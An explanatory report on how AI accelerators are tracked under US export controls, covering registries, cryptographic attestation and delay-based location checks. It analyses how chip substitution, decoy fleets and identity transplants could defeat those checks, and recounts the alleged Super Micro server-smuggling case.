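# Chip substitution, decoy fleets and identity transplant in the tracking of AI accelerators

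## How AI chips are tracked and why identity matters

Chip substitution is a way to defeat schemes that track AI hardware. Something other than the registered chip passes a check meant for that chip, while the registered chip is used elsewhere. These chips are accelerators, processors that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units). Most tracking schemes, including those that have not been implemented, arose from American export controls.

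### Why the United States wants to know where accelerators are

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers controls on exports with both civilian and military uses. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule from November, explains that the bureau controls advanced accelerators because enough computing power can train and run models that help a state develop weapons of mass destruction, coordinate cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell these chips to a company if it or its parent is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials previously presumed denial of applications to sell China the Nvidia H200 and its equivalents, but under a January 2026 BIS rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*,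 they judge them case by case.

AI chips are hard to track after the sale because a buyer in a permitted country can resell them, and the exporter may never hear of it. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, described the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that traced $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China over three months. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 IAPS report by Brass and Aarne, found that export control officials had no reliable way to learn where buyers had deployed their chips.

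### What an accelerator consists of

A die is the piece of silicon whose circuits do the arithmetic. One or more dies sit with their memory in a package, a sealed unit with electrical contacts on its underside. The package sits on a board, which supplies power and connections and usually carries smaller chips too. "Accelerator" here means the processor with its memory and board. A server holds several accelerators (eight is common in machines for AI training) along with ordinary processors and network equipment, and a data centre stacks its servers in racks.

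The layers matter because different checks examine different ones. An inspector reading a label sees the casing of a server or the outside of a board. Export controls target computing power, which comes from the die and its memory, and nobody can see those without taking the equipment apart. Technicians can also separate most of these layers from one another.

### Serial numbers, inspections and registries

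The oldest way to track chips is through paperwork. Manufacturers give each device a serial number, exporters file shipping documents, and an auditor can follow a sample of chips from factory to data centre. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate the effectiveness of this check as low. Companies can forge documents, and a chip may pass from a large distributor to any of many small resellers. BIS officials can also learn from licence applications and export filings how many chips an exporter has shipped to a customer in total, but not how many the customer still has. General record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centres in a special programme, the Data Center Validated End Users, must keep them and report twice a year.

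An on-site inspection checks a company's records against the hardware actually present. In the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company submits its inventory and a map of its racks in advance, and inspectors then read the serial numbers on a random sample of devices. They consider this effective but expensive. Its effectiveness also depends on what the inspectors examine. US prosecutors allege that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro passed off non-working replicas as servers they had already shipped to China. Video inspections cost less, but a company could stage the scene or feed the auditor synthetic footage. Cost matters because the $450 million the administration has requested for BIS for 2027 would still not close the agency's resource gap.

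Inspectors can only confirm that the right chips are present if they know which chips should be there. They could check this against a registry of the kind IAPS describes, which lists each chip's unique identifier, the company that bought it and the place or country of deployment. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS set up a central registry and use it to request randomly chosen chips by serial number. The owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship the requested chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. The two argue that the burden on owners would be small because data centres already replace failed chips, at a rate of about nine a year per 2,000 in one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs. Because of these replacements, a registry goes out of date unless owners report every swap.

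The basic weakness of a serial number as an identity is that anyone who can read it can copy it. Staff receiving returned chips would have to watch for a number moved from one chip to another, or a replica with the right markings.

### Attestation with an identity key

A cryptographic identity is harder to copy. An advanced accelerator contains an identity key, a secret number unique to that device. The device signs messages with this key but never sends the key itself. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the secret key produced a signature.

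To check a device, the verifier sends it a challenge, an unpredictable request such as a fresh random number. The device signs the challenge and returns the signature, which the verifier tests against the public key on record for that device. Replaying an earlier answer would fail because that answer signed a different number. This kind of signed statement is called an attestation, and it can also cover the software the device is running.

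IAPS compares the idea to the registers that let phone networks reject stolen handsets. Every handset has a unique number, which the network looks up when the phone connects. A handset transmits the number itself, but an accelerator keeps its key and transmits only proof of having it. For this reason, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors screen chips by serial number first, then confirm the result with attestation from a powered-on chip. Attestation works over a network, so the verifier need not visit, but a valid signature doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore or Shenzhen.

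### Working out the distance from the delay

GPS can locate a chip to within about 3 metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS estimates that faking them can cost as little as about $200. Methods that rely on nearby phone masts or wifi networks are accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in good conditions, but they depend on public infrastructure with a poor security record and would typically need an antenna on the die.

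Brass and Aarne therefore favoured delay-based location verification, which puts a limit on how far away a device can be by timing its answer. The verifier runs landmark servers at known places. A landmark sends a challenge, starts a clock and stops it when the signed answer comes back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and no signal in the fibre goes faster. The message has to travel out and back, so if the landmark measures a round trip of *T* milliseconds, and the device needs at least *p* milliseconds to compute its signature, the distance *d* in kilometres obeys

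*d* ≤ 200 × (*T* − *p*) / 2

A verifier who does not know *p* can set it to zero, which loosens the bound but keeps it valid. A round trip of 1 millisecond then puts the device within 100 kilometres of the landmark, and one of 10 milliseconds within 1,000. Assuming a minimum computing time tightens the bound. If signing takes at least 2 milliseconds, a round trip of 3 milliseconds puts the device within 100 kilometres rather than 300. This tighter bound is safe only if nothing else could produce the signature faster.

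The formula gives the maximum distance to the device. Real cables bend and routers add delay, so the device is usually much nearer. An owner can make a chip look more distant by delaying its answer, but this does not help someone who has to prove that the chip is close.

IAPS warns that dark fibre, meaning cable that an operator leases for its own use, avoids the usual congestion and detours. The faster replies would mislead a verifier who estimates distance from typical internet speeds, but they would not break the bound above, which already assumes a straight cable with no delays. A radio link could break it, since radio waves travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious verifier would therefore use that speed and treat a 1-millisecond round trip as a distance of up to 150 kilometres. The verifier also has to trust whoever controls the landmarks, because they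 could falsify the times they report.

The circle can be large and still be useful for export control. Suppose a company has declared a chip at a data centre in southern Malaysia, and a landmark in Singapore receives the chip's reply in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 kilometres of the landmark. It could be in Malaysia, Singapore or Indonesia, but not in mainland China or on the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. IAPS treats this kind of check as a separate and easier problem than finding a chip anywhere in the world, and considers it ready for early use. Using several landmarks narrows the area further, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

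Engineers have already demonstrated a basic version on Nvidia's H100. The 2024 proposal estimated that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, who also draw on that proposal, give a higher total of under $1 million for the firmware plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. The yearly figure matches the 100 to 500 servers, at about $25,000 each, that Transformer reports for a network near the world's major data centres. Both estimates are small compared with the profits of the companies that sell the chips. The method cannot locate a chip while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so a smuggler can divert it before anyone switches it on.

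### What is in force in December 2026

Under the newest rule in force, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence since 19 November 2026 to export advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it says there is "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms the date and the main exception. Buyers with headquarters or a parent company in the United States need no licence under this part of the rule if the exporter reports the transaction. The same rule restricts sales to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Licensing lets officials approve or refuse an export before the chips leave, and gives them a declared destination to check afterwards.

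The Chip Security Act would create a tracking requirement, but it was not yet law on 5 December 2026. Members of both houses of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Secretary would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The 2025 version allowed 180 days. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chips have been diverted.

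The bill leaves the choice of mechanism open. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include facility inspections, written assurances from companies and signals from the chip itself. The Act could therefore pass without requiring any accelerator to send such signals. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but doesn't require surprise ones, so owners would have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

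Its passage now depends on the annual defence bill. In November, lawmakers were considering it and two other chip measures for inclusion. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last that House and Senate leaders needed to attach three export-control bills, and that the full text was due within days.

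In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in tool that lets customers monitor their own chips across data centres. The tool can indicate which country a chip is in, though Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). An owner who wants to avoid tracking can leave the tool off. Nvidia has also confirmed that it is developing a way to verify a chip's location by timing messages to Nvidia's servers, reportedly for Blackwell chips first.

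Nvidia's ability to build a compulsory version is less in doubt than the industry's public position suggests. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the bill's mandates "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could do it, though they put nothing in writing.

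### What the timing measures

The distance formula gives the maximum distance to whatever produced the signature. It doesn't measure computing power, and signing takes only a key and a tiny fraction of an accelerator's computing power. If the key is inside the working accelerator and cannot leave it, the limit applies to the accelerator too. If the key is on a part that somebody can move to other hardware, or leave behind when the die goes elsewhere, the landmark measures the distance to that part. Moving an identity in this way is an identity transplant.

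An owner can also leave the hardware intact and use a genuine registered chip as a decoy. The chip stays where it should be and answers every challenge while unregistered chips do the hidden work. A dummy with no working electronics may be enough to fool an inspector who only reads labels. None of these methods requires faking a location or beating the speed of light. Timing locates whatever device answers, so the result is only as reliable as the link between the answer and the accelerator.

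## What a verified location does and does not show

When a landmark receives a valid signature fast enough, the verifier learns that something able to sign as a registered chip is within a certain distance of the landmark. An export control official wants to know whether the chip's computing power is in the permitted country and nowhere else. Inferring that from the signature requires four assumptions, and each kind of substitution makes at least one of them false.

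### From an answer to an accelerator

Researchers often treat a chip's identity and its location as separate problems. IAPS divides delay-based schemes into a part that measures distance and a part that proves identity, then concentrates on distance and leaves many questions about identity to later work. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists two open problems: verifying a chip's location and designing chip identities that are hard to fake. Nvidia's attestation service deals only with identity. It attests to a chip's firmware and security mode but not to its location, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for controlling chips over mobile networks.

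A verifier who has solved both problems still has to connect them. The step from "this identity answered from country A" to "this computing power is in country A and not elsewhere" is sound only if all of the following are true:

1. The answer comes from the device that holds the registered identity.
2. The identity is still in the die for which the manufacturer created it.
3. The die is part of a complete, working accelerator.
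4. The registry lists every relevant accelerator and describes each one correctly.

If the identity, the die and the rest of the accelerator are still together, a verified answer shows that the accelerator is in country A and not elsewhere. But officials care about a company's total computing power, and locating one chip in Malaysia gives them no information about chips that nobody listed, so they also need a complete registry. Inspections depend on the same assumptions, and the "answer" in an inspection may be only a serial number on a label.

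| Attack | What satisfies the check | Assumption that fails | What the verifier would have to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | A non-working replica with a registered chip's label | The answer comes from the device that holds the identity | Whether the device can sign a fresh challenge |
| Identity transplant | The part that carries the identity, separated from the hardware that did the computing | The identity is still in its original die, or the die is still in a complete accelerator | Whether the parts are the original combination and still work together |
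| Counterfeit | A weaker chip that the registry records as an advanced one | The registry describes each accelerator correctly | Whether the device performs like the model on record |
| Working decoy | A genuine registered accelerator in its proper place | The registry lists every accelerator | Whether the owner has others |

An identity transplant can make a verified location misleading in two ways, depending on where the manufacturer put the key. If the key is on a small separate chip, an owner could leave that chip answering in the permitted country and use the die elsewhere. If the key is inside the die, the identity and the die stay together, but the die may have lost the memory it needs for AI work and still be able to sign, because signing takes little computing.

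For this reason, a signature is poor evidence that a working accelerator is present. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for better evidence by giving the device heavy calculations and timing the results. Their method is meant for a verifier that trusts neither the GPU nor its host computer. They present the timings as rough indicators of activity, not proof of it.

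A counterfeit chip undermines location checks from the moment it is registered. Suppose a company registers a cheap graphics card as an H200. The card may have its own key, answer every challenge and never leave the building. Every later check confirms the location of the graphics card, while the H200 that should be there can be anywhere.

When a decoy fleet works, every answer the verifier receives is true, and the owner relies on the verifier to conclude wrongly that the compliant fleet is the whole fleet.

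### Relaying, copying and tampering

Three other attacks can look like substitution. In relaying, a nearby machine passes on messages from the genuine accelerator, which is far away, so the timing should reveal the extra distance. In key copying, someone extracts the secret key from an accelerator and loads it into another device, so both can sign as the same chip. In firmware tampering, the owner changes the software on a genuine accelerator so that it misreports its state or activity.

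Ordinary operation can closely resemble relaying. According to a later draft that builds on the IAPS proposal, most accelerators cannot run the verification procedure themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server handles the messages for them. The draft requires that this processor only pass on the accelerator's signatures and be unable to produce them. But if the accelerator signs only once, at the start of a session, and the processor then answers the timed messages alone, the landmark measures the distance to the processor, and the accelerator could be in another country.

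Copying a chip's key can have the same result as substituting the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner could move the real chip and leave a decoy to answer in its place. They worry mainly about a decoy with an extracted key, because Nvidia did not design Confidential Computing, the system that holds the keys, to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also treat key extraction as the main security problem for chips that attest to their own location.

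A manufacturer has to make the key impossible to read to prevent copying, and impossible to move to prevent a transplant. A security chip that never reveals its key but can be removed from the board intact would prevent only copying. Scher and Thiergart describe a design that could prevent both, in which a sealed enclosure holds the accelerator and a secure processor, and disables the accelerator if anyone tampers with the enclosure.

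### One identity, one accelerator

If a manufacturer has solved these problems, an identity cannot leave its accelerator and can answer only while the accelerator works. Each verified identity then requires one real, working accelerator. An owner cannot hide a registered chip by having something else answer for it, so a registered chip that passes the check cannot be in a secret data centre at that moment.

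The argument puts a limit on how much an owner can hide. Let *N* be the number of accelerators the owner has registered, *C* the number whose presence the verifier has just confirmed, and *U* the number the owner has but never registered. The number of hidden accelerators *H* obeys

*H* ≤ *U* + (*N* − *C*)

A company might register 1,000 accelerators and want to run 400 of them in secret. If inspectors only read labels, it can move 400 and put dummies in the racks. If the keys can be removed from the boards, it can leave 400 keys behind and move the hardware they came from. If each identity is bound to a whole working accelerator, all 1,000 have to stay where they are, and the company has to find 400 more that the verifier doesn't know about. A working decoy therefore helps only if the hidden chips were never registered, or if they are registered but nobody is checking them.

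The decoys can do legitimate work full time, so a company that needed them anyway pays nothing extra for the cover they provide. But they don't free any registered chips for use elsewhere. To run chips elsewhere, the owner has to acquire unregistered ones, which is ordinary smuggling.

### Whether the argument holds for real chips

The weakest point today is the claim that the identity cannot be separated from the chip. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has a private key, but it is unclear how well Nvidia has secured it. They think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, and estimated in 2024 that better-protected ones would take at least two years to develop. A reseller working through a shell company has far less ability to extract a key than a state with a semiconductor laboratory, so the same chip may be secure enough for a smuggling case but not for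 a treaty between rival powers. The identity also needs protection against transplants, which depends on where each manufacturer stores the key.

Tee and Happel propose replacing stored keys with measurements of a chip's physical variations, but this would still need the assumption. They would have to show that nobody can produce the right measurement in time without live access to the chip. If an owner could simulate the chip, or store enough of its earlier answers, one identity would again be available in two places. If the owner could run the measurement faster than the verifier expected, the time saved could hide a longer signal path.

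The limit on hidden chips also applies only at the moment of the check. A chip that responds from Singapore on Monday could be flown elsewhere on Tuesday. When the challenge comes over the network, the owner has no time to bring the chip back, because the response is due within milliseconds. A request to deliver the chip to an embassy within 24 to 48 hours is weaker, since a chip just across a border might return in time. Scheduled checks are weaker still if the owner can use the chips elsewhere between them.

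*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed secure processor, attached to each AI chip, that could verify or enforce rules about the chip's use. It suggests having chips log when they were on and off, so that owners would have to explain the gaps to inspectors. The logs are meant to make secret tampering harder, but unexplained gaps could also draw attention to a chip that someone has moved.

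A verifier who cannot check every chip can check a random sample. If each registered chip has a probability *p* of selection and the owner has moved *h* of them, the chance of selecting at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*h*

Aarne and Petrie use this reasoning for tests of newly made devices. If inspectors test one device in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. The same arithmetic applies to location. With a 1% sample, an owner who has moved ten chips has about a 10% chance of being caught, rising to 63% for 100 chips and 99% for 500. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting the movement of many chips than of a few. It also assumes that the selected chip must respond to the check itself. If a dummy can respond in its place, even checking every chip won't reveal that any have moved.

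The verifier must also decide how to treat chips that stop reporting. IAPS counts this among the signs that should prompt an investigation, but a chip may stop reporting because it is broken, in storage or behind a firewall. The draft based on the IAPS proposal would have owners report resales and retirements, so that fewer of these cases need explaining.

Slow answers are just as ambiguous. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. At the speed of light in fibre, a signal could travel 35,600 kilometres and back in that time, which is further than the distance between any two places on Earth, so the answer rules out no location. Judging by the IAPS trials with real landmark timings, the most cautious form of the test, which assumes signals travel at the speed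 of light in a vacuum, may fail to confirm the location of nearby chips more than half the time.

A fast answer can show that a device is nearby, but a slow or missing one does not show that it has left. In *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen recommend combining timing checks with physical inspections to follow up leads. They consider this the most robust feasible approach, but also think the shortcomings of location verification have received too little attention.

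### Whether the registry is complete

A verified location cannot reveal a chip that was never registered. Even ambitious verification schemes may not address this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the data that flows in and out of declared AI clusters, but it treats preventing undeclared computing as out of scope. Evidence that the registry is complete has to come from other sources, mainly the supply chain.

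The prospects for tracking new chips are fairly good. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, so the parties to an international agreement could track each chip from the factory. Aarne and Petrie also propose registering data centres, chip factories and some of the factories' equipment, and inspecting all of them at random. Inspectors at a data centre would look for unregistered clusters, which cannot be found by checking only registered chips.

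Keeping the registry correct after the first sale is harder. Avellar and Grunewald would like it to cover re-exports from third countries, but doubt that every government and reseller would cooperate. The CSET report recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after it has changed hands several times. That body could be the Bureau of Industry and Security, the chip designers or a trusted third party. Without one, a seller and a buyer could each expect the other to report a transfer, and the registry would still list the old owner.

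How complete the registry has to be depends on its purpose. To check whether a company still has the American chips it bought, officials need a full list of those chips. To check that nobody is secretly training a dangerous model, governments need a list that includes accelerators from every manufacturer. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that stockpiles of uncontrolled chips matter when the aim is to uphold a worldwide rule, but can matter less when the aim is to govern particular actors and hardware. They add that most real policy goals need some assurance about everyone.

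### Hard cases

A broken accelerator left in its rack may be unable to answer the verifier. The verifier then gets no response, just as it would from a smuggled chip, but this is not substitution because nothing has passed a check. If the computing circuits have failed but the key still works, the broken chip passes a check meant for a working accelerator. That fits the definition of substitution even if nobody intended it, though it hides no computing power unless a working accelerator is missing from the count.

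The greater risk is that an owner reports a healthy chip as broken, has it removed from the registry and sells it. At the replacement rate that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would have about 450 genuine replacements a year, enough to hide a few false reports. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that a chip leaves the registry only when someone has seen it destroyed.

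Repairs are another difficult case. Suppose a technician moves a die from a damaged board to a new one, and the accelerator goes back into the same rack. If the identity is in the die, it stays with the computing power. The registry may need a new serial number for the board, but the other assumptions still hold. If the identity is on the board, the repaired accelerator responds with the new board's identity, and the old board may still be able to respond with the original one.

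That repair is physically the same as an identity transplant. It becomes substitution if the owner lets the old board keep responding as if the accelerator were still attached. An honest owner reports the repair, and the verifier cancels the old identity and links the new one to the die. The verifier therefore needs to know what happened to the leftover parts as well as to the repaired chip.

Accelerators sold before tracking began are often in no registry at all. Using one in secret is not substitution, because it was never subject to a check that another chip could answer in its place. But these chips are a source of the unregistered hardware that makes a working decoy useful. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that there were already millions of AI chips and, to their knowledge, no central record of them. A firmware update could add location checks to older chips that already have suitable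 keys, but an owner who wants to keep a chip hidden has no reason to install it.

Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records and any existing government registries. They expect it to achieve high coverage easily, because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres. They accept that a census could not rule out secret government data centres, since governments can press companies to falsify records. They aim instead to reduce uncounted computing power to about the level of other marginal sources, such as consumer graphics cards. In the inequality above, such a census makes *U* small but cannot show that it is zero.

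In the last case, a company keeps all its registered chips in Malaysia and rents their computing power to a customer in China. The right accelerators respond from the right place and the registry is correct, so this is not substitution and the conclusion about location is true. Someone might object to who is using the chips, but even a perfect location check would not reveal that. The draft based on the IAPS proposal excludes this case for the same reason.

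Checking who uses the chips takes different evidence. Avellar and Grunewald suggest audits of how much computing each cloud customer receives. The cloud provider would multiply the number of accelerators by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the time they were running, then check the total against its billing records. It would report the results twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to an accredited auditor. A customer could still split its work among several providers, so Avellar and Grunewald also want providers to share information. As of July 2026, export rules did not directly regulate cloud access, but the November rule on data centres that rent to Chinese companies makes the customer list as important as the location of the chips.

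## Dummy servers and swapped labels

A dummy server contains no working accelerator, so it cannot answer a cryptographic challenge, but it can satisfy an inspector who only reads labels and counts boxes. US prosecutors say smugglers staged thousands of dummies in Southeast Asian warehouses that were supposed to hold servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators.

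### What prosecutors allege

On 19 March 2026 a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment of three men. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president of Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the Justice Department's press release on the indictment, does not name the company. Super Micro identified itself the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) and noted that it was not a defendant. The allegations described below have not yet been tested at trial.

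On paper, the customer was a Southeast Asian firm that prosecutors call Company-1. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed its executives to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

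Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, quotes text messages from the indictment in which Liaw urged an executive at Company-1 to speed up orders before 13 May, when new export restrictions were due to start. Company-1 was already Super Micro's 11th-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million in sales.

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. He allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own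 staff for an audit in late 2024.

For a stricter audit in August 2025, Sun and Chang allegedly filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas in Super Micro boxes. Sun planned for about 100 people, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. KEYT reported that the auditor allegedly spent the audit off site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 paid for, while Sun supplied photos and videos of the staged servers. Sun then told Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. New orders followed within days.

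It is unclear how many of the 2,107 units were dummies. The Justice Department refers to thousands of dummies over the whole scheme, while Gerut puts the number staged for the August audit in the hundreds.

In December 2025 BIS sent an officer for a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at the location listed in their paperwork. Prosecutors say some of the August dummies were back on display. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and the replicas. Warehouse surveillance cameras recorded them. During the inspection Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael", from Company-1's law firm, and answered the officer's questions. Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, so it is weaker evidence than the August audit that dummies can fool someone.

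### What Sun has admitted

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods from the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The March indictment did not include the obstruction count. By pleading guilty, Sun admitted the offences, but his plea does not confirm every detail that prosecutors have published, such as the size of the staging crew or the false name. Nor does it resolve the allegations against the other two men.

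The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The court is due to sentence Sun on 8 September 2027. The authorities have not disclosed the terms of any cooperation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). His trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The lawyer argued that the company's response could produce documents that matter to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court.

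### Why labels and counts were not enough

If the allegations are true, each check relied on evidence that the people under inspection controlled. Chang chose the auditor in 2024, and Sun chose what to photograph in August 2025. The officer who came in December was there in person, but could see only labelled boxes and the replicas inside them.

A more diligent auditor might have done no better in August. A walk through all three warehouses would have revealed many server-shaped objects in the manufacturer's packaging. Counting them and reading their labels can confirm that there are enough objects and that the labels carry the expected numbers, but not that there are accelerators inside.

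A serial-number sticker identifies only the surface it is attached to, so a smuggler can print a copy for a dummy server or move the original sticker there. Copying leaves two objects with the same number, which an inspector could notice if both turned up. Moving the sticker leaves only one, and the real server in China no longer carries its identifying number. Because the labels can be moved, a smuggler can also reuse the same dummies for whichever shipment an inspector asks about next.

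Storing the servers in a warehouse also helped, because nobody expects a boxed, switched-off server to answer a challenge. It might have looked odd, though, that a customer had bought so much expensive equipment and left it in boxes. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector without a list of serial numbers can still check the building. If it does not or could not house roughly as many chips as the owner bought, there has probably been a violation. The alleged false leases would have suggested on paper that the customer had room for the servers, but a visit to the leased data centre would have tested whether that was true.

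The auditors' independence also mattered. Super Micro's compliance staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments, but they worked for a company where a co-founder allegedly wanted the sales to go through. Under Avellar and Grunewald's procedures, BIS or accredited outside auditors would carry out the inspections, but no accreditation system for such auditors exists yet.

In August 2026 Super Micro announced that a board-led inquiry had found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, according to Gerut (2026), *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. The company also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policies. An earlier internal inquiry, in 2024, reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls,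 although the smuggling was under way at the time if prosecutors are right about the dates.

### Testing the device instead of the label

Avellar and Grunewald use the case to argue for stricter on-site inspections. Before a visit, the company would submit the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors, and the inspectors would check them again on arrival. This is aimed at people like "Michael", but a company could list a fake lawyer, so inspectors would need to confirm the name with the law firm.

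Inspectors would also examine labels and stickers for signs of tampering. This adds little time to a visit but may miss a swap, because an ordinary sticker may come off cleanly and an inspector who has never seen an original may not recognise a replacement. Arms-control inspectors have developed tags that show damage when someone moves them.

The most important change is to test whether the equipment works. A replica with no electronics fails as soon as somebody tries to switch it on. Testing is harder in a warehouse, which may lack the power and cooling that AI servers need, so inspectors might have to take sampled machines to a data centre. They would also need to define "working" carefully, since a cheap computer inside the right casing could start up and light its indicators.

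Powering on a server does not show which server it is. If Company-1 had kept 20 genuine servers and sent the rest to China, it could have relabeled those 20 to match whichever servers the inspector wanted to see, and all of them would have started normally. To catch this, the inspector needs an attestation whose signature matches the public key the manufacturer recorded for the serial number being checked. A server with eight accelerators should return eight valid signatures. If one were enough, the owner could leave one chip in the machine and sell the other seven.

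| Check | Exposes a non-working replica? | Exposes a working server with another server's label? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the serial number | No, if the label is convincing | No, if the label is convincing |
| Examining the label for tampering | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Powering on the machine | Yes | No |
| Attestation matched to the serial number | Yes | Yes, if the key cannot leave its accelerator |

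Avellar and Grunewald concede that attestation takes more time and resources than reading labels, so they use it only to confirm the results of a serial-number screen. If inspectors attest only machines with suspicious labels, they will miss a dummy whose labels look right. They must therefore also attest some machines chosen at random from a pool that includes those with perfect labels.

Video can replace some visits, but the August audit shows what can go wrong when the owner films. Avellar and Grunewald propose two safer versions. In one, fixed cameras watch the equipment continuously, each in view of another that would record any tampering. Each camera also carries a cryptographic certificate, which lets the auditor check that the footage comes from that camera. In the other, staff carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them where to go, which rack to open and what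 code to hold up.

The code makes it harder to pass off old or synthetic footage as live. It does not show whether a server is real or a replica, and opening the case on a video call adds only a little information. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection as medium in effectiveness and in-person visits as high. An auditor could strengthen a video inspection by sending a challenge to the machine on screen and checking the signed reply, though the reply alone would not prove that the machine on screen sent it.

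### Requests to return a named chip

An inspector can also have chips sent in, through the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose. The owner would have to send the chips to the embassy or consulate by an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS, which makes it harder to post them from an unauthorised place. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock while the originals are away. A chip that was missing, late or tampered with would lead to further investigation or an on-site inspection.

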